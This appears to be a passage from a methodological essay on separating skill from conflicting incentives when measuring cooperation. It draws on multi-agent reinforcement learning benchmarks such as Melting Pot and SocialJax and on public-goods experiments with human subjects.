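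However, the rules of that game seem to allow a better policy. Agents may send as many pieces as they like, including ones nobody has requested, and they keep a copy of each. If every agent sent everything it held to everyone else in the first round, all ten would hold all 100 pieces by the second. Each could then complete two tasks in each of the remaining 19 rounds, for a total of 380. o3-mini's 102.8 tasks would then be 27% of the best total instead of 50%.

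Another benchmark is the score of an ideal central planner, a single decision-maker who sees everything and chooses every agent's actions. Separate agents can't beat this score, and they may not be able to match it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a temptation of 7, a planner can make exactly one player defect, which two identical programs choosing independently can't reliably arrange, however skilled they are.

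In practice, the planner may be one capable agent. *CooperBench* (2026) found that coding agents working together did much worse than a single agent with the same total workload. Dividing the work therefore hurt performance, but a single agent also makes mistakes, so its score is only a rough estimate of the best possible total.

Researchers can also measure the skill shortfall against the best score found by any method. Willis and colleagues did this in Commons Harvest, where seven agents pick apples from patches that regrow more slowly as they empty and never recover once bare. They trained groups that kept different shares of their own rewards, and the best group averaged 540 apples. But one agent alone in the same orchard collected more. As Willis and colleagues point out, groups trained on a team reward would have done better if one agent had followed the solitary agent's policy while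 the other six stood in an empty corner. The best score found is therefore only a lower bound on the best possible score, and a skill shortfall calculated from it may be too small.

None of these errors affects the incentive gap, because the gap is calculated without the best total. A tester who has only a range for the best total can report a range for the skill shortfall and a single estimate of the incentive gap.

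### When the incentive gap is negative

Sometimes agents do better with conflicting rewards than with a common one, which makes the gap negative. If the true gap is zero and the standard error of the measured gap is 5.7, about one test in six will produce a gap below −5.7 by chance. A larger negative gap suggests that the common reward has made the task harder.

In Externality Mushrooms, another game that Willis and colleagues studied, five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red one rewards only the agent that eats it, while a green one rewards everybody a little. The group's total reward fell slightly as the agents shared more of their rewards. Eating green mushrooms benefits even a selfish agent in the long run, because each one eaten makes more green ones grow, which the others then eat. There was therefore little conflict for sharing to remove, and Willis and colleagues suggest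 that sharing only made it harder for each agent to learn which actions earned reward.

A common reward can lower agents' earnings even in a game where their interests conflict. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, trained six agents in Cleanup, a computer version of the orchard problem with a river instead of a ditch. Agents that received the group's average reward earned 230.3 each. When their own reward counted for 20% and the group average for 80%, they earned 305.5. In a typical run with the fully shared reward, four agents cleaned and two picked, and the cleaners received so much from the pickers' apples that they had little reason to learn to pick. With the 20% weight on their own reward, two cleaned and four picked.

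Wholly selfish agents did worst in this experiment, so the incentive gap was positive. But the same kind of agent could learn to earn at least 75 more than the common-interest group did, so the control overstated the skill shortfall and understated the incentive gap. *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning* (2022) reports a similar result in the same game, where two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than one team of six.

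A tester should report a negative gap rather than round it up to zero, because it may mean that the control is hindering the agents. If so, the positive gaps in the same study may also be too small.

### What else is in the incentive gap?

Some of the first system's gap of 30 may be a loss that any competent, self-interested players would produce, so the gap may not measure how unwilling its agents are to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two such players defect and get a total of 2 instead of the 6 they would get by cooperating. If a tester has told them to maximise their own payoffs, they have followed their instructions, and the gap of 4 is due more to the game's payoffs than to the players.

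Game theorists describe the loss from selfish play with the price of anarchy, which compares the best possible total with the total in the worst equilibrium. The same comparison provides a benchmark for the incentive gap. If skilled selfish players would lose 60 points because their incentives conflict, agents who lose 30 may be more cooperative than their incentives alone would predict.

Another part of the gap is distrust. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) separates greed, where a player gains by exploiting a partner who cooperates, from fear, where a player defects to avoid being exploited. The Prisoner's Dilemma involves both, but the Stag Hunt involves only fear, because a hunter whose partner goes after the stag does best by joining in. So if a group of self-interested hunters does worse in the Stag Hunt than in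 its common-interest version, greed can't be the reason.

People may often defect because they fear that their partner will. In an experiment described in *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (2024), participants chose whether to cooperate and also predicted what their partner would do. In 70.5% of defections against a human, the participant expected the partner to defect. In the other 29.5%, the participant expected cooperation and chose to exploit it. Against an AI partner, the figures were 59.4% and 40.6%. Distrust may explain less than these numbers suggest, because participants who expected defection might have defected even if they had expected cooperation, or might have predicted defection to justify a selfish choice.

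The gap also includes skills that players need only when their interests conflict. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can sustain cooperation with tit-for-tat, copying what the partner did in the previous round. The player has to notice when the partner is shirking, which Willis and colleagues say can be difficult, and then retaliate without starting an endless feud. Other games reward players who can make a believable promise or negotiate a division of the gains. Players with a common reward don't need to deter each other or bargain over shares, so agents can score perfectly on the competence baseline and still lack the skills they need to cooperate when their interests conflict.

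### Cooperative agents that cannot agree

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, studied a failure of this kind. They tested learning methods that reliably produce cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma on games with more than one reasonable way to cooperate. In the simplest, an unequal battle of the sexes, two players repeatedly choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. If they choose different concerts, both get nothing, so neither gains by splitting up. Bach gives the higher total and Stravinsky the fairer division, so two well-meaning players can want different outcomes.

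The researchers trained agents with two learning methods. With LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), each agent accounts for how its own changes will affect what the other agent learns. With the other method, a version of tit-for-tat for more complex games, an agent learns one policy that maximises a chosen measure of the group's success and another that punishes a partner for departing from the first. With this second method, they trained some agents to maximise the total payoff and others to accept a lower total for a more equal division.

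The agents usually cooperated with their training partners, but they were also tested with strangers from separate training runs, as might happen if two companies each built a system to negotiate for them. *Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an earlier working draft by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, gives the payoffs in the concert game. LOLA agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with their training partners but only 1.30 and 0.70 with strangers, so their total fell by half. Tit-for-tat agents did almost as well with strangers as with training partners if both had learned the same measure. If one had learned to maximise the total and the other to favour equality, each kept going to its own concert and both got nothing. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where there is only one obvious way to cooperate, separately trained LOLA agents cooperated without trouble.

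In the control game, each player receives the sum of the payoffs, so both get 5 for Bach, 4 for Stravinsky and nothing for splitting up. If agents trained on this reward always choose Bach, their competence baseline is 5, which is also the best total. The two tit-for-tat agents with different measures reach 0 in the original game. The skill shortfall is therefore 0 and the incentive gap is 5, so the whole failure counts as an incentive problem. That is correct in that the two measures favor different concerts only because the payoffs are unequal. But it would be wrong to call the agents unwilling to cooperate, since both were trying to follow a cooperative principle.

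The working draft also shows why a common reward makes such disagreements easier to resolve. Suppose that, before playing, both players announce which outcomes they will accept, and a random draw picks one on both lists. If both accept either concert, they average 3 and 1.5. The first player can get 4 by accepting only Bach, and the second can get 2 by accepting only Stravinsky, if the other accepts both. If both hold out, they get nothing. When two outcomes are worth the same to everybody, players lose nothing by accepting either and have no reason to hold out, so a common-interest control doesn't test whether an agent knows when to give way.

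Stastny and colleagues then gave their tit-for-tat agents some of the missing skill. The new agents checked whether a partner who seemed to misbehave was following another reasonable principle, and if so, they could switch to that principle instead of punishing. In a more complex game, in which two agents collect coins on a grid, one pairing of agents with different principles had scored 0.12 out of 1. When one of the two could switch, the score rose to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which one. The payoffs had not changed, so much of the loss must have come from the agents' inability to recognise and adapt to a different principle.

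This flexibility may not be purely a skill. Stastny and colleagues found that flexible agents lose out to stubborn ones, which get their preferred outcome by refusing to move. An agent might therefore understand its partner's principle and still hold out for its own, which looks much more like a motive. The incentive gap is the same whether the agent holds out in this way or fails to understand the principle.

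### When the gap does reflect motive

These objections are much weaker in one type of game, the strict social dilemma. Willis and colleagues define it as a game in which, whatever the others do, each player earns more by defecting but raises the group's total by cooperating, and everybody prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 qualifies. The Stag Hunt does not, because a player earns more by defecting only if the partner defects too.

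Players in a single round of a strict dilemma cannot reciprocate later and have nothing to bargain over. In the control version, every player receives the group's total payoff, so each does best to cooperate whatever the others do. An agent that cooperates in the control but defects in the original game shows that it can find the cooperative action and that a private gain was enough to change its choice.

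Players who are willing to cooperate only if their partner does can still defect out of distrust. A tester can rule this out by letting the partner move first, because an agent that defects after seeing its partner cooperate cannot be protecting itself. If the agent understands the payoffs and responds to them, the fairest reading is that it puts its own payoff ahead of the group's. If the tester instructed it to maximise its own payoff, that priority may come from the instruction rather than a lasting disposition.

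The control is least needed in such a simple game, because almost any agent can find the right action once the rewards are equal. It is more useful in longer games where the choice is a strict dilemma but acting on it takes skill. Willis and colleagues tested for such a dilemma in Commons Harvest by training one set of agents to pick with restraint and another to pick greedily, then mixing them in every proportion. An extra agent always earned more by being greedy, but the group's total rose with every restrained agent. In Clean Up, their seven-player version of the river game, at least two agents have to clean at once to reduce the pollution, so a lone volunteer achieves little. A gap there may partly reflect the difficulty of finding a second cleaner.

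The check covers only the policies the researchers trained. A group that learned to retaliate against greedy pickers might leave them no better off for being greedy, and the gap would then again include skill at reciprocity.

### Too inept to exploit

An agent can also look more cooperative than it is because it lacks the skill to take advantage of others. Suppose a third system scores 80 both with a common reward and in the mixed-motive game. Its incentive gap is zero, perhaps because its agents hold back from exploiting one another or because they haven't learned how.

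An agent tested early in training might seem peaceful only because it has not yet learned to fight. Simple games hide this possibility because defecting takes no more skill than cooperating. Leibo and colleagues point out that in longer games an agent has to learn both. In their Gathering game, two players collect apples and can fire a beam at each other. Two hits remove the other player for a while, but firing itself earns nothing. To profit from aggression, a player has to aim well and then collect more apples while the rival is gone. Agents learned to fire more often where apples were scarce, and when training changed their firing rate, the rate nearly always rose.

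A common-interest control can't show whether agents are too inept to exploit others, because its agents have no reason to exploit anybody. This also matters for predicting how agents will behave as they improve. If they cooperate only because they are inept, their cooperation may disappear, whereas a real preference for the group's success could survive.

To tell restraint from an inability to exploit, a tester needs to measure that ability separately. One method is to pair the agent with partners who always cooperate, instruct it to earn as much as possible at their expense, and compare its earnings with those of a skilled exploiter. An agent that succeeds here but holds back in the ordinary game is showing restraint. A reinforcement-learning agent already pursues its own reward, so the equivalent test is to train a new agent for much longer against fixed copies of the original agent's partners.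 If the new agent finds a profitable way to exploit them, the original agent missed it.

Another option is to reward each player according to how far it finishes ahead. This keeps only the zero-sum part of the game, and an agent that cannot win under this rule probably lacks the skills needed for conflict. The test is imperfect because it also rewards players for lowering their own score to hurt a rival, which isn't worthwhile in the original game.

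A language model may refuse an instruction to exploit others, and its earnings alone can't show whether it refused or was unable. Instead of giving that instruction, the tester can make exploitation easy, for example by adding a single action to Gathering that aims and fires the beam automatically. If the third system's total stays at 80 when that action is available and profitable, its agents are probably choosing not to exploit each other. If the total drops to 50, they had held back only because they lacked the ability.

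## What have games with aligned incentives shown about people?

People, too, can look more cooperative than they are because they have not worked out how to profit at others' expense. Economists have met this problem mostly in public-goods games. In the standard version, every token given to the common fund makes the group richer, but a selfish player does best by giving nothing. Yet Andreoni (1995) notes in *Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* that players in ten-round games usually start by giving about half their tokens and still give 15–25% at the end.

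This giving may come from mistakes rather than generosity. The selfish optimum is to give nothing, so a player who makes a mistake can only give too much. Suppose half the players are selfish and understand the rules, while the other half misunderstand them and give a random number of tokens from 0 to 10. On average the group will give a quarter of its tokens, though nobody wants to help anybody. If the selfish optimum were 5 tokens, the mistakes would cancel out, because the random choices would also average 5. Andreoni points out that results come much closer to the selfish prediction in experiments on competing firms and shared resources, where the selfish optimum lies in the middle of the scale.

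Economists have used two methods to tell mistakes from kindness in games where players give to a shared fund. Some have removed the reasons for kindness and counted any remaining giving as error. Others have raised the return from the fund until giving everything is also best for the giver, so that players who make mistakes give too little rather than too much.

### Giving when there is nobody to help

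Andreoni had 120 economics students play ten rounds in groups of five, and he reshuffled the groups after every round so that nobody could build a reputation. Each student got 60 tokens a round and earned one cent for each token kept. A token given away paid half a cent to every group member, including the giver. Giving a token therefore cost the giver half a cent but raised the group's total earnings by 1.5 cents.

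One set of 40 students received what they earned. For a second set of 40, pay depended only on how their earnings ranked in their group of five, from 95 cents for the highest to 65 cents for the lowest. Keeping every token was still the best choice, but the five payments always added up to $4, so giving could no longer make the group richer. This rule keeps the conflict and removes the common interest, which is the reverse of a common-interest control. Andreoni treats anyone who still gave under this rule as confused. The last 40 students learned their rank but received their ordinary earnings, because knowing their rank might change their behaviour even when it didn't affect their pay.

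| Condition | Share of tokens given | Students giving something in an average round |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pay | 44% | 72% |
| Ordinary pay, rank shown | 23% | 57% |
| Pay by rank | 13% | 26% |

Andreoni uses the 26% who gave when paid by rank as his estimate of how many people were confused. Another 31% gave only when the group could gain from it, which he attributes to kindness. The remaining 15% or so stopped giving once they could see their rank, and could have been either kind or confused. Averaging over the rounds, he concludes that kindness accounts for between 43% and 67% of the decisions to give, and confusion for the rest.

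The result is much less certain if we count tokens instead of people. The number of tokens students gave under ordinary pay fell by almost half when they learned their rank, and the experiment can't show whether the information cleared up a misunderstanding or made them more competitive. Andreoni also expects his method to overstate confusion, since pay by rank is harder to understand than ordinary pay. One student who was paid by rank kept everything for the first half of the experiment and then gave all his tokens to "give others a chance", which is counted as a mistake under this method.

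In *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Houser and Kurzban (2002) replaced the other people with computers. At the University of Arizona, 20 students played an ordinary ten-round public goods game in groups of four, and another 32 each played with three partners they knew were computers. Before each decision, these 32 saw how much the computers would give that round and a reminder that nothing they did could change it. A student who gave tokens to this group lost money and helped no one else.

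The students still gave the computers' fund 28.6% of their tokens, compared with 52.8% in the groups of people. By this measure, confusion accounts for 54% of ordinary giving. This is close to Andreoni's estimate, which is reassuring because the two methods probably err in opposite directions. Andreoni's pay by rank makes the game harder to follow, so it may overstate confusion. Houser and Kurzban announced the computers' contributions, which makes the game easier to follow, so they may have understated the confusion in an ordinary game. Their method could also overstate it, since a few students may have given tokens to save the experimenters money.

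The two experiments suggest different reasons why giving falls from round to round. In Andreoni's data, confusion explained 81% of the decisions to give in the first round and only 14% in the last. Over the first half of the game, kindness grew as confusion shrank, so total cooperation stayed fairly steady. Cooperation fell later, when most students understood the rules, and Andreoni suggests that kind players gave up after others failed to respond. Houser and Kurzban found no sign of kind players giving up. Giving to the computers fell from 46% to 14% of tokens, while giving among people fell only from 62% to 51%. The difference, which they attribute to social motives, therefore grew from 16 to 37 percentage points. They explain the decline in giving by a fall in confusion rather than a fall in kindness.

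Both results may be correct for the players tested. Andreoni's students met new partners every round, while Houser and Kurzban's Arizona study had only five groups, each of which stayed together. In a lasting group, even a selfish player may give early on to encourage the others to give, which would be pointless with computers whose contributions are already fixed. Some of what Houser and Kurzban count as a social motive may therefore be selfish strategy.

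Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games*, point out that it is also hard to tell why players start giving less. Players usually see both what their groupmates gave and what they earned themselves, so a player who gives less may be disappointed in the others or may have noticed that giving loses money. They separated the two kinds of information in an experiment with 616 participants in Switzerland and concluded that learning mattered more than conditional cooperation.

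The first round of a game is the worst round for measuring willingness to cooperate, and a one-shot game has only that round.

### When giving everything pays best

Raising the return above one token makes giving everything the best selfish choice. Confused and spiteful players can then only give too little. Comparing the two versions gives a rough test of what drives the mistakes. If the random players described earlier faced a game in which giving all 10 tokens was best, the group would average 7.5, which is as far from the top as 2.5 is from the bottom. If confusion is the only cause, the shortfall in giving in the aligned game should therefore be about as large as the excess in the dilemma. Kindness should make the shortfall smaller than the excess, and spite should make it larger.

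*The Spite Dilemma Revisited* (Saijo, Shen and colleagues, 2007) describes the design of Saijo and Nakamura's *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments* (1995). Groups of seven students at the University of Tsukuba in Japan played ten rounds in which each unit they gave returned 0.7 to every player, and ten in which it returned about 1.43. Some groups started with the low return and others with the high return. A player who wants the most money should give nothing at the low return and everything at the high return. Saijo and Nakamura found that players fell short of full giving at the high return by at least as much as they exceeded zero giving at the low return. At the high return, a player who keeps a unit loses 0.43 but costs each of the other six players 1.43, and so moves one unit ahead of all of them. A player who wants to finish first should therefore give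 nothing, even though giving everything would earn the most money. Saijo and Nakamura called this the spite dilemma.

If people gave too little in the aligned game and too much in the dilemma by the same amount, mistakes could explain both without spite, so the size of the difference matters. When Saijo and colleagues tested the Japanese data again, the shortfall was significantly larger than the excess. They put average giving in the aligned game below 7.7 units out of 10 when people played it second, and below 6.1 when they played it first. The order made no clear difference to giving in the dilemma.

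They then ran the same experiment with 56 students in Shanghai. The Chinese students gave more than the Japanese students in both games, and their shortfall in the aligned game was smaller than their excess in the dilemma. Confusion can't easily explain the difference between the groups, because more confused students should have given more in the dilemma but less in the aligned game.

The evidence that Japanese students are spiteful is weaker than this comparison suggests. *The "Spite" Dilemma* (Brunton and colleagues, 2001) used the same design with Canadian students and, according to Saijo and colleagues, found no spite. That could be a difference between countries, but *A Four Country Comparison of Spite, Cooperation and Errors* (Brandts, Saijo and Schram, 2000) did not find spite in Japan either, even though Saijo was one of the researchers who had first reported it there.

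In every round, Brandts and colleagues had each player divide nine tokens between a private account and a group fund at ten different rates of return, then drew one of the ten at random to determine the pay. In their main Japanese sessions, a token in the fund always paid 8 yen to each of four players, while a token in the private account paid anything from 2 to 38 yen. At 2 or 6 yen, a selfish player should give everything. From 10 to 30 yen, the game is a dilemma. At 34 or 38 yen, giving reduces even the group's total, because the fund pays out only 32 yen per token. The design shows how the same person errs in both directions under one set of instructions, so differences in behavior between the two games can't be due to having different players.

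Across 20 twelve-player sessions in Japan, the Netherlands, Spain and the United States, behaviour differed little between countries. The results did not confirm earlier reports of Japanese spite and were inconsistent with the idea that people give only because they are confused. The Tsukuba result may therefore reflect those students, or the way they played, more than it reflects Japan. The students sat in one classroom and watched the experimenters write each round's total on the blackboard, so a student who saw a low total could have retaliated by contributing less in the next round.

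In *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences, can explain human cooperation*, Kümmerli, Burton-Chellew and colleagues (2010) changed the public-goods game so that players would earn most by giving everything. People gave more than in the ordinary game, but still not the full amount. Neither selfishness nor concern for the group can explain this, since either motive would lead people to give everything. Kümmerli and colleagues propose a simpler explanation for both games, which is that people avoid extreme choices. This would make them look slightly generous in the ordinary game, where players earn most by giving nothing, and slightly mean in the changed one.

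The result shows that partial giving in a dilemma is weak evidence of a wish to help others, but it does not rule out kindness, because people in the aligned game may still have held back for fear of finishing behind their groupmates. Players still saw their groupmates as competitors, which fits that fear at least as well as it fits a dislike of extreme choices.

### The same people in both games

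Average contributions don't show whether the people who hold back in the aligned game are selfish, kind or confused. Gavassa Pérez ran both games with the same 318 students at the University of Nottingham as part of a PhD thesis. The students played the two-person game described earlier, with a return of 0.6 in the dilemma and 1.2 in the aligned version. Some played the dilemma first and others played the aligned game first. They had to answer questions about the incentives correctly before continuing, and they learned nothing about their partners' choices until the end.

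Each student filled in a table stating how much they would give if their partner gave 0, 10, 20 or 30 tokens. Free riders always give nothing, unconditional cooperators always give everything, and conditional cooperators give more when their partner gives more.

| Type | Dilemma | Aligned game |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 80% | 58% |
| Free riders | 11% | 1% |
| Unconditional cooperators | 3% | 34% |
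| Other patterns | 6% | 8% |

Most people did not follow their material interest in either game. In the aligned game, choosing 30 tokens earned the most whatever the partner did, but only a third of the students chose it every time.

Of the 255 people who were conditional cooperators in the dilemma, about 160 were still conditional in the aligned game and about 80 gave everything. Those 80 made up three quarters of all the unconditional cooperators in the aligned game, while free riders from the dilemma made up fewer than a fifth. Selfish and kind people both have reason to contribute everything in the aligned game, so a tester who saw only that game might take full contribution as a sign of either motive. In this group, however, it came mostly from people who had also been willing to cooperate at a cost to themselves.

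Of the 35 free riders, about 19 gave everything in the aligned game, as selfish players should. About 13 became conditional cooperators, although they could have earned more by always giving everything. Only two students in the whole experiment gave nothing in both games, as someone who cared only about finishing ahead would, so strong spite was very rare in Nottingham.

### Confusion, envy or spite?

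The 160 students who were conditional cooperators in both games are the hardest to explain. In the aligned game, a conditional cooperator gives less when the partner gives less, and so earns less than they could. The reason could be a dislike of finishing behind, a wish to punish a partner who gives little, or confusion. It does not look like spite, because a spiteful player would try to give less than the partner and finish ahead.

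Envy is a plausible motive because a student in this game can avoid falling far behind at little cost. Gavassa Pérez estimated how much each student disliked trailing, partly from the offers they refused in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide some money and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. By these estimates, at least three quarters of the students disliked trailing enough that they should have matched their partners in the aligned game, but only 58% were conditional cooperators of any kind. The estimates may be too high because people can also refuse a low offer out of anger at the proposer.

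Envy is a worse explanation for the 80 students who matched their partners in the dilemma and gave everything in the aligned game. They would have to dislike being ahead strongly enough to match a generous partner in the dilemma, but dislike being behind so little that they would give everything to a stingy partner in the aligned game. Fehr and Schmidt's model of inequality aversion rules out this combination, because in it people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

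Two other motives fit these students better. Someone who wants to help both themselves and whichever player has least may match their partner in the dilemma but should always give everything in the aligned game. Even when they are the player with least, each token they give there leaves them better off. Someone who wants to avoid blame can behave the same way. Gavassa Pérez had the students rate the morality of every combination of contributions, from −50 to +50, as outside observers. In the dilemma, giving nothing to a partner who gave everything scored −34 on average, while giving everything to a partner who gave nothing scored +37. The ratings in the aligned game were very similar, even though giving there was also profitable. Based on the average ratings, a student who chose the most profitable action that was not blameworthy would give 10, 10, 20 and 30 tokens in the dilemma as the partner's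 contribution rose, and 30 every time in the aligned game.

In a statistical comparison of motives in the aligned game, inequality aversion, which combines envy and guilt, accounts for the largest share of the explained variation, at 34%. The partner's contribution alone accounts for 21%, blame avoidance for 20%, reciprocity for 15% and spite for 9%. These shares describe how well each theory's predictions match people's choices, and they don't prove that the motives caused those choices. The 21% is another reason for caution, because it means that many people responded to what their partner gave in ways that none of the theories predicted. Some may have copied others out of habit.

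The control questions make gross misunderstanding less likely, but they do not rule out such a habit. A student can work out the payoffs correctly when asked and still fall back on a rule of thumb when deciding. The students also had no chance to learn, and in Andreoni's experiment confusion was greatest in the first round, even though his students also knew the rules.

Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, tested whether people who match others' contributions do so out of habit. In three of their four games, the contribution that earned a player the most was somewhere between nothing and everything. In one of these, each member of a group of four had 20 tokens and would earn the most by giving 7, whatever the others gave. Compared with giving 7, matching partners who gave nothing would cost the player £1.47 and each partner £2.80. Matching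 partners who each gave all 20 tokens would cost the player £5.07 but earn each partner an extra £5.20.

Fallucchi and colleagues identified about a quarter of their participants as strong conditional cooperators. Most of them matched what others gave only when it helped the group. When matching would have hurt everybody, they gave the amount that earned them the most. Somebody following a habit would have matched in both cases, but these people understood the incentives well enough to see when matching stopped making sense.

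This seems to conflict with the Nottingham result, where most conditional cooperators held back even when it hurt both players. The difference may lie in how far behind givers finish compared with what they gain. In the game with an optimum of 7, a player who gives 7 tokens when the others give nothing gains £1.47 and finishes £1.33 behind each of them. In the Nottingham game, a student who gave everything to a partner who gave nothing gained 6 tokens and finished 30 behind. An envious person might accept the first outcome but refuse the second. The two studies also classified people differently. Strong conditional cooperators in the first study had to come close to matching others token for token, while the Nottingham students only had to give more when their partners did.

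A team reward would help to separate these explanations because envy would no longer give the Nottingham students a reason to match a partner who gave little. Those who still did so would be retaliating, following a habit or confused. An aligned-incentive game leaves envy in place alongside these other causes, so a tester who used it as the control would mistake some envy for a lack of skill. The error could be large, since 160 of the 318 students gave conditionally in both games.

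### How a small conflict spoils coordination

In the linear public-goods games, the most profitable choice in a single round does not depend on what the others do, so we can learn little about coordination from these experiments. In coordination games, the best choice depends on what the other players choose. For example, two people who have to name the same place without talking often succeed by choosing the most obvious one. The economist Thomas Schelling called this a focal point.

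In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) tested what happens when players' interests differ slightly. In one game, pairs of people in Chicago had to name the same building, either the famous Sears Tower or the less famous AT&T Building. When matching on either building paid both players the same amount, they usually matched by choosing the Sears Tower. When each building paid a different player very slightly more, the Sears Tower's fame helped much less, and many more pairs failed to match.

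Suppose two players each name a building. If both name the Sears Tower, the first player gets $101 and the second gets $100. If both name the AT&T Building, the amounts are reversed. If they name different buildings, both get nothing. The players have little reason to fight over a dollar when $100 is at stake, but the difference gives them something to consider besides the Sears Tower's fame, and considering it can lead them to name different buildings.

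Crawford and colleagues suggest that part of the explanation is that people reason only a step or two ahead. A player might guess that the other will choose their own favourite 60% of the time. Going along with the other's favourite is then worth $60 on average, and holding out for one's own is worth $40.40. If both players reason this way and give way, the first names the AT&T Building, the second names the Sears Tower, and both get nothing. A player who thinks one step further will expect the other to give way and will name their own favourite, but two players who both do this will also fail to match.

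The control game would remove this problem. If each player received the sum of the two payoffs, both would get $201 at either building, and only the famous name would distinguish the buildings again. If 80% of players then named the Sears Tower, two players choosing independently would match 68% of the time. If 70% of players in the original game named the other's favourite instead, only 42% of pairs would match, compared with 50% if they tossed coins. Pairs would then earn about $52 less on average than in the control game, although the players disagreed about only $1.

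All $52 would count towards the incentive gap, because the loss disappears when the payoffs are equal. The size of the gap doesn't measure greed, since most players in this example lost money by being too accommodating. Stastny and colleagues' agents failed for almost the opposite reason, because each insisted on a different fair way to cooperate.

When the conflict is larger, the same reasoning can lead players to hold out. Suppose a player's favourite building paid $200 and the other still paid $100. Against a partner who chose their own favourite 60% of the time, holding out would earn $80 on average and giving way would earn $60. Both players would then name their own favourite and fail to match again. The totals would look similar in the two games, so a tester would need to record the choices to see that players gave way in one and held out in the other.

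## What does training on a team reward show?

Reinforcement-learning agents, unlike people, have to be retrained when their reward changes, so the usual experiment compares two groups. Researchers train one group of agents in a game, each on its own reward. They then train a second group from scratch in the same game, with the same learning algorithm and amount of practice, but give every agent the team reward. They compare the groups' returns, meaning the reward collected over one episode, and count it under the original rules for both groups. If the second group earns more, the difference is the incentive gap.

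The second group's score may set the competence baseline too low, because a team reward is harder to learn from than an individual one.

### Melting Pot

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, made this comparison using Melting Pot, a set of 21 games in which agents move around a map collecting things and sometimes obstruct each other. The researchers trained agents with three learning algorithms, for a billion steps each. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each, in which agents received the group's average reward, except in the purely competitive games, where that average is always zero.

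Overall, the prosocial agents did worse than the selfish ones. However, most of the scores behind this finding come from tests with unfamiliar partners, and they count only the tested agents' own rewards. In one test, a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single agent joins seven others that always cooperate, and it must exploit them to score well. Selfish agents trained with A3C, one of the three algorithms, scored 30.9 and prosocial ones 5.7. A common-interest control measures how well a group does together, so failing to exploit cooperative partners is irrelevant to it.

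Agents' scores with their training partners come closer to a matched pair. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, selfish agents earned nothing with any of the three algorithms. Prosocial agents earned 37, 73 or 189 each, depending on the algorithm, and only they did clearly better than agents that moved at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma game, prosocial agents earned between 19 and 23, and selfish agents earned about 7.

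In some other games the team reward lowered the return. One of these is Pure Coordination, in which eight players collect coloured items, and two who meet earn a reward if they have collected the same colour. No colour is better than another, so there is almost no conflict for a team reward to remove, and any fall in the return must come from chance or from the difficulty of learning. The return fell with all three algorithms, by 7%, 11% and 27%. Leibo and colleagues trained only one group per algorithm and game, so the smaller falls may be due to chance.

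Commons Harvest shows the opposite problem, where selfish agents earn less when they are more skilled. In the open version of the game, trained selfish agents earned about 16 each, while agents moving at random earned 30, presumably because random movement was too inefficient to strip the patches bare. Prosocial agents earned between 51 and 66. A tester who had stopped training the selfish agents early might have found a smaller incentive gap.

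### Nine games and five levels of sharing

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the set to more than 50 games. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine games, mostly from that set, to run on graphics processors. Training for a billion steps in the game Coins takes less than three hours with *SocialJax*, compared with about 150 hours with one publicly available version of the older code. The speed matters because a tester has to repeat the whole training for every reward rule.

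Three kinds of game show how different the results can be.

In Clean Up, seven agents each earn a reward of 1 for every apple they pick. After the first 50 steps, a tile of the river becomes polluted about every second step. Apples grow more slowly as pollution builds up, and stop growing once it passes a certain level. Agents earn nothing for cleaning the river. Guo and colleagues found that at least three agents have to cooperate before apples grow.

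In Commons Harvest (Harvest), seven agents also earn 1 per apple. At each step, a picked apple has a 2.5% chance of growing back if at least three other apples are nearby, 0.5% if there are two, 0.1% if there is one, and zero if there are none. The open version has no inner walls. The closed version puts the apples in two rooms, each with one entrance, so a single agent can defend a room. In the partnership version, each room has two entrances, so defending it takes two agents.

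In Coop Mining, six agents dig for ore. An agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1. Mining gold gives each miner 8, but only if between two and four agents work on it within three steps, so an agent that starts on gold and gets no help receives nothing.

The main learning algorithm was independent PPO. Each agent becomes more likely to repeat an action when the reward that follows is higher than expected, and less likely when it is lower. It treats the other agents as part of the environment. The agents learned almost identically whether they all shared one neural network or each had its own.

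They trained agents on individual rewards, on a common reward, and at three levels of reward exchange in between. They describe each level by the ratio of what an agent gains when a partner earns a reward to what it gains when it earns the same reward itself. The ratio is 0 for individual rewards and 1 for a common reward. At a ratio of 0.5 in a group of seven, each agent keeps a quarter of its own reward and receives an eighth of every partner's.

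| Game | Individual | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Common | Share of shortfall due to incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 39 | 93 | 162 | 163 | 164 | 100% |
| Harvest: Open | 67 | 70 | 283 | 393 | 420 | 100% |
| Harvest: Closed | 71 | 191 | 311 | 323 | 338 | 100% |
| Harvest: Partnership | 69 | 136 | 292 | 328 | 342 | 100% |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1260 | 1780 | 1310 | 970 | 54% |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 727 | 741 | 729 | 726 | 95% |
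| Mushrooms | 232 | 342 | 415 | 410 | 398 | 91% |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 184 | 299 | 342 | 505 | 100% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 144 | 233 | 260 | 226 | 227 | 72% |

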